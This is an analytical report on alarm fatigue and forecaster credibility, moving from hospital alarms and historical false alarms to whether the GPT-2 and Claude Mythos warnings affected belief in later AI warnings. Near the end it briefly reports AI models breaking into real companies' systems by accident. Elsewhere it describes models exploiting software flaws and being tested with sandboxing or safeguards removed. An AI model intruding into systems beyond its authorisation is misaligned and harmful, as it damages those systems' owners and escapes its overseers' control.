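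Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, a gradual loss of response to the same alert. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, which was about flu vaccination for older people, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The results suggest that clinicians were struggling to find useful alerts among useless ones, rather than becoming numb to a familiar message. But six reminders are a small sample, and an earlier study found that doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Overriding a reminder is often the right decision, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that patients were harmed.

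Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial that more closely resembles receiving official bulletins. In it, Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. If people would otherwise remember half of the messages, one more per week would reduce that share to about 37%.

### Why air traffic controllers did not stop responding

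Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts, but they don't seem to neglect the true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they failed to answer true ones or answered them late. A companion paper on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found that losses of safe separation were no more common where there were more false alerts.

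The main reason is that controllers often didn't need the alert. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. A controller who has already told a pilot to turn knows why the alert sounded and can safely ignore it, whereas a nurse down the corridor can't see the patient and has to walk to the room or guess why the alarm sounded.

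The study doesn't show how controllers would respond if 99% of alarms needed no action, as on the hospital ward, because even a centre where 58% of alerts are false has a far lower rate of unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, gave higher estimates. They used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of these conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were a nuisance. Controllers also relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise, so their own view of the traffic gave them the least protection in the cases where they most needed an alert.

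### Security operations centres

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can send security analysts mostly false alarms, a problem that better software can only partly solve. Suppose a company's network records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits the researcher Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem and describes it as still a primary cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

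There is less evidence about how analysts respond. In a 2020 paper, *Cry Wolf*, William Roden and Lucas Layman describe an experiment in which 51 participants judged 50 alerts about logins from two distant cities, such as London and Moscow half an hour apart. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to a set in which half the alerts were false and 26 to a set in which 86% were. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alerts correctly.

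The two groups were equally accurate, but their decisions may not have been equally useful. If people judge real and false alerts correctly 75% of the time, three-quarters of the alerts they escalate will be real in the first set, but only a third in the second. The second group could also have missed attacks without lowering its overall score much, because its set had only seven real alerts. Most importantly, the typical participant finished in under 16 minutes and had no other work to do. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge a set of mostly false alerts, and can't show how analysts respond after months of them.

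### Which remedies work?

Hospitals can easily reduce the number of alarms, but doing so safely is harder. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which monitors sounded when a patient's blood oxygen fell below 85%, rather than the usual 90%. This cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Based on the trial's data, a 15-second delay before the alarm would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but could delay detection of a sudden, severe fall. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so delays could prevent many alarms.

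Fewer alarms don't necessarily lead to better responses. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. This could happen without any change in their behaviour. If pharmacists accept seven alerts out of 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always ignore, they will accept seven out of 50, or 14%. Removing those alerts still saves them time. Training may also help. Nurses in one study responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing them and 46.9% afterwards, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*.

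Graded alarms, which sound different for more serious problems, are promising but have weaker support. Two hospital studies reported fewer alarms after regrading them, but both involved other changes at the same time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found that graded drug alerts had proved feasible only in single-site studies. Grades also help staff choose which alarms to answer only if the higher grades stay rare. The San Francisco monitors already had four grades, from a silent message to a continual triple beep, and still produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The hospital had changed several of the manufacturer's silent messages to audible alarms, including the one for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat.

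The best evidence for including probabilities in warnings still comes from LeClerc's road-salting experiment, in which a stated probability improved students' decisions. Nurses' quick responses to alarms for lethal heart rhythms suggest that professionals would use probabilities too, but a trial would have to separate the effect of likelihood from that of severity.

### Notices about AI risk

Dated capability warnings are too rare to cause alarm fatigue by themselves. But regulators and security teams receive them alongside company risk reports, incident notices and lists of newly discovered software flaws, which AI has made much longer. None of these studies tested how people respond to that mixture. The findings about volume and repetition probably apply best, because clinicians and readers of public health messages also had to find what mattered in a stream of text. If an agency combines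 five notices about the same model into one, people are more likely to remember it.

Risk levels raise the same problem as the San Francisco monitors. OpenAI's policy of planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity may be prudent for a developer, but a regulator can't use a label that applies to every new model to decide which one to examine first.

It also matters whether recipients can check a notice themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of leading models, so its staff are more like the controllers, who can see the aircraft. A hospital's security team usually has to take the developer's word for what a model can do or spend time it doesn't have checking. False alarms are likely to reduce the hospital team's attention to later notices more, even if the team is just as competent.

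## What happens to a forecaster's reputation when a warning does not come true?

A hospital that can't check a warning itself has to judge the forecaster who issued it, partly by their earlier mistakes. In experiments, forecasters lose credibility when events go against them, and they usually lose more if they sounded certain. It is harder to tell whether famous historical false alarms made people doubt the next warning, because writers often claim they did without measuring it.

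### When an "unlikely" event happens

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how the wording of a forecast affects an expert's credibility when an outcome described as unlikely happens. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 km. One group read that this was "unlikely", another that it had a "20% likelihood", and two more groups read both expressions, in different orders. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 km, and rated the expert again.

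The expert lost credibility in every group, most when the forecast used only the word "unlikely" and least when it used only a number. Putting "unlikely" before the number did significantly worse than using the number alone, but putting it after the number did not. In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, the expert kept as much credibility with a range of 10–30% as with a flat 20%. In a third, narrowing the range to 15–25% had no significant benefit.

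People may judge the word "unlikely" harshly because they take it to mean "almost impossible". When shown a chart of possible floods and asked how far the water is "unlikely" to reach, people tend to choose a distance beyond any on the chart. If a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 0% and the event happens, the forecast as they understood it has a Brier score of 1, compared with 0.64 for a 20% forecast.

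Reading "unlikely" changed what participants thought of the expert but had no overall effect on their stated willingness to evacuate a city or pay for insurance afterwards. However, participants gave up nothing by choosing to evacuate, and many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, so the result may not apply to real evacuations.

The experts in these experiments had been too reassuring, as Britain's NCSC was when it called fully automated cyber attacks unlikely. Stating a probability as a number seems to help less after the opposite mistake, a false alarm. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier study by the same team, found that numbers protected the expert's credibility when an "unlikely" event happened, but not when a "likely" event failed to happen.

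Jenkins and Harris (2018) suggest in a conference poster that the direction of a phrase explains the difference. "A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "doubtful" and "unlikely" draw attention to it not happening, even if people attach similar probabilities to them. In an experiment with 436 people, experts seemed less correct when their phrase had pointed away from what happened. This did not clearly affect their credibility when the probability was low, so "a small chance" had only a limited advantage over "doubtful". When the probability was high, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" of a flood that never came lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite". But people in pilot tests read those phrases as about 80% and 70%, so the first expert had also made a bolder forecast.

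The follow-up journal article, Jenkins and Harris (2020), found that the direction of a probability phrase also matters when the more probable outcome occurs. If that is right, a forecaster who says "a small chance" should keep more credibility than one who says "unlikely" if the event happens, and less if it doesn't.

Forecasters can also lose credibility by giving a low probability, even before anyone knows the outcome. In a conference talk, Neto (2023) reported that people found forecasters who gave lower probabilities less credible. This held for climate, sales and recession forecasts, and when the participants were experts. Someone who honestly puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 5% may therefore be tempted to exaggerate, because exaggerating would not hurt their credibility until the deadline, while the low figure would do so immediately.

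### Confident advisers who make mistakes

The classic experiments on confidence and error concern witnesses in court. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, found that a mistake damages a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The confident witness was more credible until the transcript revealed a mistake about when a thief had left a room, after which the unsure witness was more credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident who had both made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. The unsure witness again became the more credible one after the mistake was revealed, even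 though it did not concern the accident.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the same idea with small cash prizes for accuracy. Their 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row. The adviser expressed either about 95% or about 30% confidence. Participants learned the true weight each time and later rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5:

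| Adviser's confidence | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

The confident adviser lost 1.77 points for being wrong, while the unsure adviser lost 0.83. This difference is reasonable. If errors are independent, a well-calibrated adviser who claims 30% confidence will be wrong five times in a row about 17% of the time, compared with about once in three million runs of five for one who claims 95%.

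The penalty depends on people finding out about the mistakes. In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave one group free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, gave another group none, and charged a third group a lottery ticket each time they wanted it. They measured persuasion as how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

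| Feedback on the adviser | Persuasion by a confident adviser | Persuasion by an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, the confident and unsure advisers did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. In the other two groups, the confident adviser was clearly more persuasive, whether right or wrong. People were also less likely to check the confident adviser, who most needed checking. When feedback cost a ticket, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The confident adviser was about twice as persuasive among people who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. People chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

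Finding out whether an AI warning was right takes time and effort, so a confident forecaster can be influential for a long time before any mistake becomes known, and many listeners will never learn of it.

### Hedges, reasons and luck

Merely admitting that one might be wrong does little to protect a source's reputation. In *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, Collins and Hahn (2019) had 204 people rate the reliability of sources from 0 to 100. Sources that had made no surprising claim averaged about 77. Sources whose surprising claim proved wrong averaged 25 without a hedge, 22 with "I suspect", and 30 with "I might be wrong, but I think". The uncertainty ranges for these last three averages overlapped, so there was at most weak evidence that the longer hedge helped. However, all the claims seemed implausible from the start, and the sources offered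 no evidence for them. Collins and Hahn suspect that a source who gives reasons would lose less credibility.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that people regain trust in a confident speaker who was wrong if they learn that the speaker had strong evidence. For example, a witness who identifies the wrong passenger because the man has an identical twin has made an understandable mistake. Confident speakers who were right also lost trust if their evidence turned out to be weak. Earlier experiments with opposing witnesses by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly found that credibility depended on whether the witnesses' beliefs had been justified.

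But listeners can take the reasons into account only if they know them. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who judged forecasters by comparing their reports with the outcome overreacted to whether a report was accurate. A public that sees only the outcome will therefore tend to blame even a good forecaster for bad luck.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

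In early February 1976, a young soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, of a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers. In March, David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the 1976–77 season and recommended vaccinating the whole country. Within days, the health secretary, David Mathews, dropped the qualification and told the White House budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. President Gerald Ford announced the vaccination programme on 24 March.

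The pandemic never came. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the government suspended it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Sencer lost his job in early 1977.

The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories built on little evidence. They criticised officials for treating the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it as one, when they could have stockpiled it and waited for a second outbreak, and for paying too little attention to the long-term credibility of their institutions. They did not fault officials for taking the virus seriously.

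That last criticism concerns a risk to credibility, but there is little evidence that the public later disbelieved health officials because of 1976. People did turn away from the programme itself, but some did so in October, before anyone knew whether the forecast would fail, after three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections and several states paused vaccination. When the next flu pandemic arrived in 2009, about 27% of Americans were vaccinated against it, compared with about a fifth in 1976. That comparison shows no sign of lasting damage, but it can't rule it out, because the vaccine supply, the disease and the population had all changed. The side effects also make the case a poor test, because a person who distrusted the next vaccine might have been thinking of the paralysis rather than the failed forecast.

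### The World Health Organization after 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus on 11 June 2009. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, had said in April that all of humanity was under threat during a pandemic, although by June she called this one moderate. The virus spread around the world, but by the time the WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many people had feared, and governments had large stocks of unused vaccine.

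Critics treated the WHO's 2009 declaration of a swine flu pandemic as a false alarm. In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *BMJ* reported that drug companies had paid experts who helped write WHO guidance. In 2011, an official review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO for confusion over how it defined a pandemic and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

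The forecast of a pandemic was correct, and the dispute was about its severity. The reported death toll was misleading because most people who die of flu are never tested in a laboratory. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range about 152,000 to 575,000). By then the public argument was largely over, so many people had judged the WHO by a count that was probably about 15 times too low.

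The direct evidence of a loss of trust comes from one country, Switzerland. Adrian Bangerter and colleagues surveyed 602 people there in the spring of 2009 and again a year later, and reported in 2012 that trust had fallen in almost all the institutions they asked about. Because the decline was so general, it could have had causes other than the WHO's warnings. Three-quarters of the people the researchers had written to also did not complete both surveys. The study ended before the next emergency, so it can't show whether people took later warnings less seriously.

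A perceived false alarm may also make a forecaster less willing to issue later warnings, apart from any effect on whether the public listens. Some commentators have argued that criticism of the WHO over the 2009 flu pandemic had this effect, and that this is why it waited until August 2014 to declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly inference. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed a different concern: officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

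### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack around mid-May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war very unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger more seriously, and the army began a costly partial mobilisation and an alert known as Blue-White. No attack came, and the army ended the alert in August. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked while most of Israel's reserves were still at home.

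Disbelief in October is better documented here than in the other two cases. Zeira's staff had again judged war unlikely, despite large troop movements and warnings from well-placed sources, and the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, recorded the mistake in detail. It is less clear that the spring alarm caused this disbelief. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had explained the failure by saying that Sadat had made him mobilise twice at great expense, so he did not take the third threat seriously. That would be a textbook cry-wolf effect, but the evidence is an enemy's second-hand account, and Dayan had reason to excuse himself.

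The Agranat Commission put more weight on a theory that Israeli intelligence had held since before the spring. According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Anyone who believed it would have doubted the October warnings even without the May alarm. That alarm may still have mattered because it made Zeira look right. A false alarm can raise the standing of the person who dismissed it, even if their reasoning was wrong.

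If Egypt's president, Sadat, meant to attack in May but postponed, the warning was five months early. If he was bluffing, as he later claimed, it was a false alarm, and Israel also learned from the bluff to ignore the signs of an attack.

### The year 2000 problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the standard example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900 and could miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Some forecasters expected power cuts, bank failures and worse. Governments and companies spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs in the United States and an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

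Programmers who had worked on the repairs said the quiet night proved they had succeeded, while sceptics said it proved the money had been wasted. The quiet night alone can't settle the argument. If someone thinks the danger was equally likely to have been serious or trivial, seeing a repaired system work should barely change their mind. A thorough repair had, say, a 95% chance of preventing a visible failure if the danger was serious, and there would have been no failure anyway if it was trivial. They should therefore lower the probability of serious danger only from 50% to about 49%. An unrepaired system that kept working is much stronger evidence. If serious danger gave it only a 20% chance of getting through the night, its survival should lower the probability from 50% to about 17%.

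In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. This is good evidence against the forecasts of general collapse, but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary, because those countries often relied less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had already made for other customers.

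The year 2000 fault was real, and programmers could reproduce it by setting a test computer's clock forward. Thousands of British card terminals stopped working in the last days of December 1999 because they checked dates a few days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The warning was right about what the fault could do to unrepaired programs, but the most extreme forecasts of its effect on society were probably wrong.

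### Telling prevention from a bad forecast

"It didn't happen because we acted" is sometimes true, but the same claim can excuse almost any failed forecast. The timing of the action is often the easiest thing to check. Vaccination can't be why swine flu failed to spread in 1976, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix months before the first injection. In 1973, the mobilisation came before the expected attack and could have deterred it. Whether it did depends on whether Egyptian leaders were planning that attack, and by Sadat's account they were not.

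What happened to unprotected people or systems is better evidence, if they faced the same danger. So are failures that the precaution caught, such as a program that crashed in testing or an attack that defenders blocked. Forecasters can make the claim easier to check by stating in advance which precautions would be enough and what they expect to happen to those who don't take them. An explanation first given after the deadline deserves much less weight.

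An AI capability warning can often still be tested after people have acted on it, because prevention usually changes what people can do with a model rather than what the model can do. If a company says that its safeguards are the reason nobody has used its model to build a weapon, a tester can remove the safeguards and try the relevant tasks. If the model still fails despite a serious effort to get it to succeed, the safeguards probably weren't holding it back. If it succeeds, the capability warning was right, though there could still have been no attacks simply because nobody tried.

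## Have past AI warnings made later ones less believed?

Critics of AI companies often cite old warnings to dismiss new ones, but there is little evidence that governments or the public believe the new ones less as a result. In the best-documented case, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some of the same people worked at both companies, and sceptics came to treat the second decision as a repeat of the first, but banks and their regulators still took it seriously.

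### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts.

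OpenAI was less certain than many people remember. It called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half its samples were reasonable. It also knew other researchers could reproduce its work, so it mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a critic who wanted the company to publish the model used that phrase to describe the media coverage.

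The announcement gave no date, probability or threshold, so nobody can score it as a dated warning. But OpenAI reported what it learned as it released larger versions. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Four kinds of misuse it could imagine |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
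| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The last entry is weak evidence that the warning was a false alarm, though it is the evidence usually cited, because OpenAI had not yet released the full model and had seen public use of only the smaller versions. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also describes tests that supported the original concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, although OpenAI had not found anyone using this capability to cause harm. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already in public use. That small difference was one reason OpenAI felt able to release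 the full model.

Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it in *Import AI 375* after five years. He concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had wrongly imagined attackers as skilled as its own staff. Misuse spread only once the tools became very easy to use, and the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade content for money, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark also suspected that withholding the model had provoked other groups into building copies to prove OpenAI wrong.

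Much of the distrust came before anyone could know how the warning would turn out. In the same month as the announcement, the EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark recalled that some people had dismissed the episode as "weird marketing for a trinket". Later scepticism about AI companies therefore can't all be a reaction to a failed warning.

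### The case against the Mythos announcement

The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had tested the model with "sandboxing", which normally isolates a program from the rest of a computer, turned off. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus felt that "we were played", but he still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

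In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws wasn't new. He cited 2024 research in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

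Neither of these arguments depended on GPT-2. Marcus brought it up two months later, when Anthropic released a version of the model with added safeguards. *The revenge of Claude Mythos* pointed out that Clark and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei had all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement, and summed up seven years of such warnings as "scare, hype, release". Marcus wrote that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

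This suspicion is reasonable because people cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, so they have to judge the company's claims partly by how its earlier ones turned out. If a company repeatedly announces a danger, gets a lot of attention and then sells the product, its next announcement deserves closer scrutiny.

But a sincere company would follow the same sequence. If it believed that defenders needed time to repair their software, it would warn them, withhold the model, and release it once they had fixed the worst flaws or the model had better safeguards. The sequence alone therefore cannot show whether the company was sincere. How people used the extra time is more informative. In 2019 they used it to research machine-written text, but no software update could stop readers from being fooled. In 2026 software makers and banks used it to repair specific flaws. The lack of a catastrophe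 by June is evidence about harm, but tells us little about what the model could do.

Newport's technical case has weaknesses too. He cited the head of Hugging Face and the researcher Stanislav Fort as separately finding that small models could match much of Mythos's work. A reader replied on Newport's site that both were describing the same test, run by Fort's company, AISLE. The company had often given the models hints, and it called the results an upper bound on what they would achieve when searching without help. The benchmark gain also looks larger when measured by the share of the test that the model failed, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

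Mozilla and Britain's AI Security Institute later provided the independent checks that Newport wanted, and these supported Anthropic's central claim about capability. They did not support the most alarming press coverage, such as a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman, which Newport quoted, that imagined every criminal and small country being able to hack any major infrastructure. Marcus was right that the demonstration didn't show an immediate threat on that scale.

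Some people who don't think AI risk is exaggerated were also sceptical. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said the evidence at the time didn't establish a step change. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay from the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI, argued that better tools for finding flaws should help people constrain new models.

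### What banks and governments did

On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos and similar models. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release until officials had "figured everything out". The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so officials evidently acted on its warning despite distrusting it.

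Other countries followed:

- **Canada:** the central bank met the major banks on 10 April to discuss the risks.
- **Britain:** an industry group convened by the Bank of England said on 22 April that the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the financial regulator, the FCA, issued a less comfortable statement. They judged that leading models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber security, at greater speed and lower cost.
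- **The euro area:** Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks in May that having no access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction", as Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported. Large American banks, which did have access, were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found.

The ECB went furthest. Its letter of 7 July to the heads of the largest euro area banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked for a detailed action plan by 31 October. To make room for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning about systemic cyber risk on the same day as the letter.

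Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's letter sensible in highlighting the issue, but said the Bank preferred to work closely with banks and that "it is not about issuing edicts", according to MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators*. He disagreed with the ECB about how to supervise banks, not about whether the danger was real. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Bailey had also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

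Major institutions acted despite the comparison with GPT-2, but nobody knows whether the same officials would have responded differently without the earlier episode. Financial regulators are also easy to persuade with such a warning, because their job is to prepare for unlikely disasters, they can get private briefings, and banks pay most of the cost of the precautions. A small business with no security staff, by contrast, may have read only that Mythos was hype.

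### Self-interest and inaccuracy

The other common charge is that AI companies warn of danger because they profit from doing so. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies those rules are supposed to control. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

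Large AI companies have a commercial incentive to warn about AI risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained that they already have the lawyers and security teams a complex certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain if regulators examine open ones more closely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

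The critics have interests of their own. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was hypocritical, given that he and other White House advisers came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It asked the same about Anthropic, which was raising and spending billions to advance the technology it said it feared. But Anthropic has also made decisions that presumably cost it sales. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Critics can answer that the delay brought valuable publicity.

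A self-interested warning can still be true, but it is weaker evidence than a disinterested one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent laboratory would issue a warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% if it weren't, so its warning should raise the probability of danger to about 77%. A company that gains from warnings might issue one 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% if it weren't, so its warning should raise the probability only to about 39%. The listener should look for better evidence, but the company's warning is no reason to think the danger less likely.

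Sacks has made both charges. In August 2026 he repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). That charge is about why a company wants a law, which no test of a model can show. In September he said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This is a claim that the warnings are inaccurate, which testing the models could help settle.

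Amodei's proposals of November 2026 met the same response. He asked Congress for measures including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). By then AI models had broken into real companies' systems by accident and completed a difficult simulated attack. Critics were still alleging self-interest after a run of accurate warnings, which suggests that the charge doesn't depend much on the warner's record.

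### Polls, experiments and legislative records

Pew Research Center surveys of Americans do not show the fall in concern about AI that would be expected if failed warnings had made the public complacent. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and was still 50% in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because the question covers lost jobs and fake images as well as dangerous capabilities. Some people may also have stopped listening while others became more worried, which the overall share would not show.

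By contrast, the share of Americans who trusted AI companies fell from 50% in 2019 to 35% in 2024, according to surveys by the public relations firm Edelman. Failed warnings might have contributed, but so might disputes over privacy, copyright and jobs. Together, the polls suggest that people can lose trust in AI companies without becoming less afraid of AI, much as coastal residents in South Carolina doubted their governor but still left when a hurricane approached.

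No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a failed AI warning makes people less likely to believe later ones. Such a test would tell half the participants about an AI prediction that missed its date, then give everyone the same new warning. Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested other questions. In three survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias. This shows that such warnings can still persuade, but the participants were not first told about an earlier warning that had failed.

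The legislative evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted how often lawmakers cite failed AI predictions, or checked whether bills do worse when lawmakers cite them. One prominent veto counts against the idea that past warnings have made later ones less believed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models. He objected that the bill focused on a model's size and cost rather than on how people would use it, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

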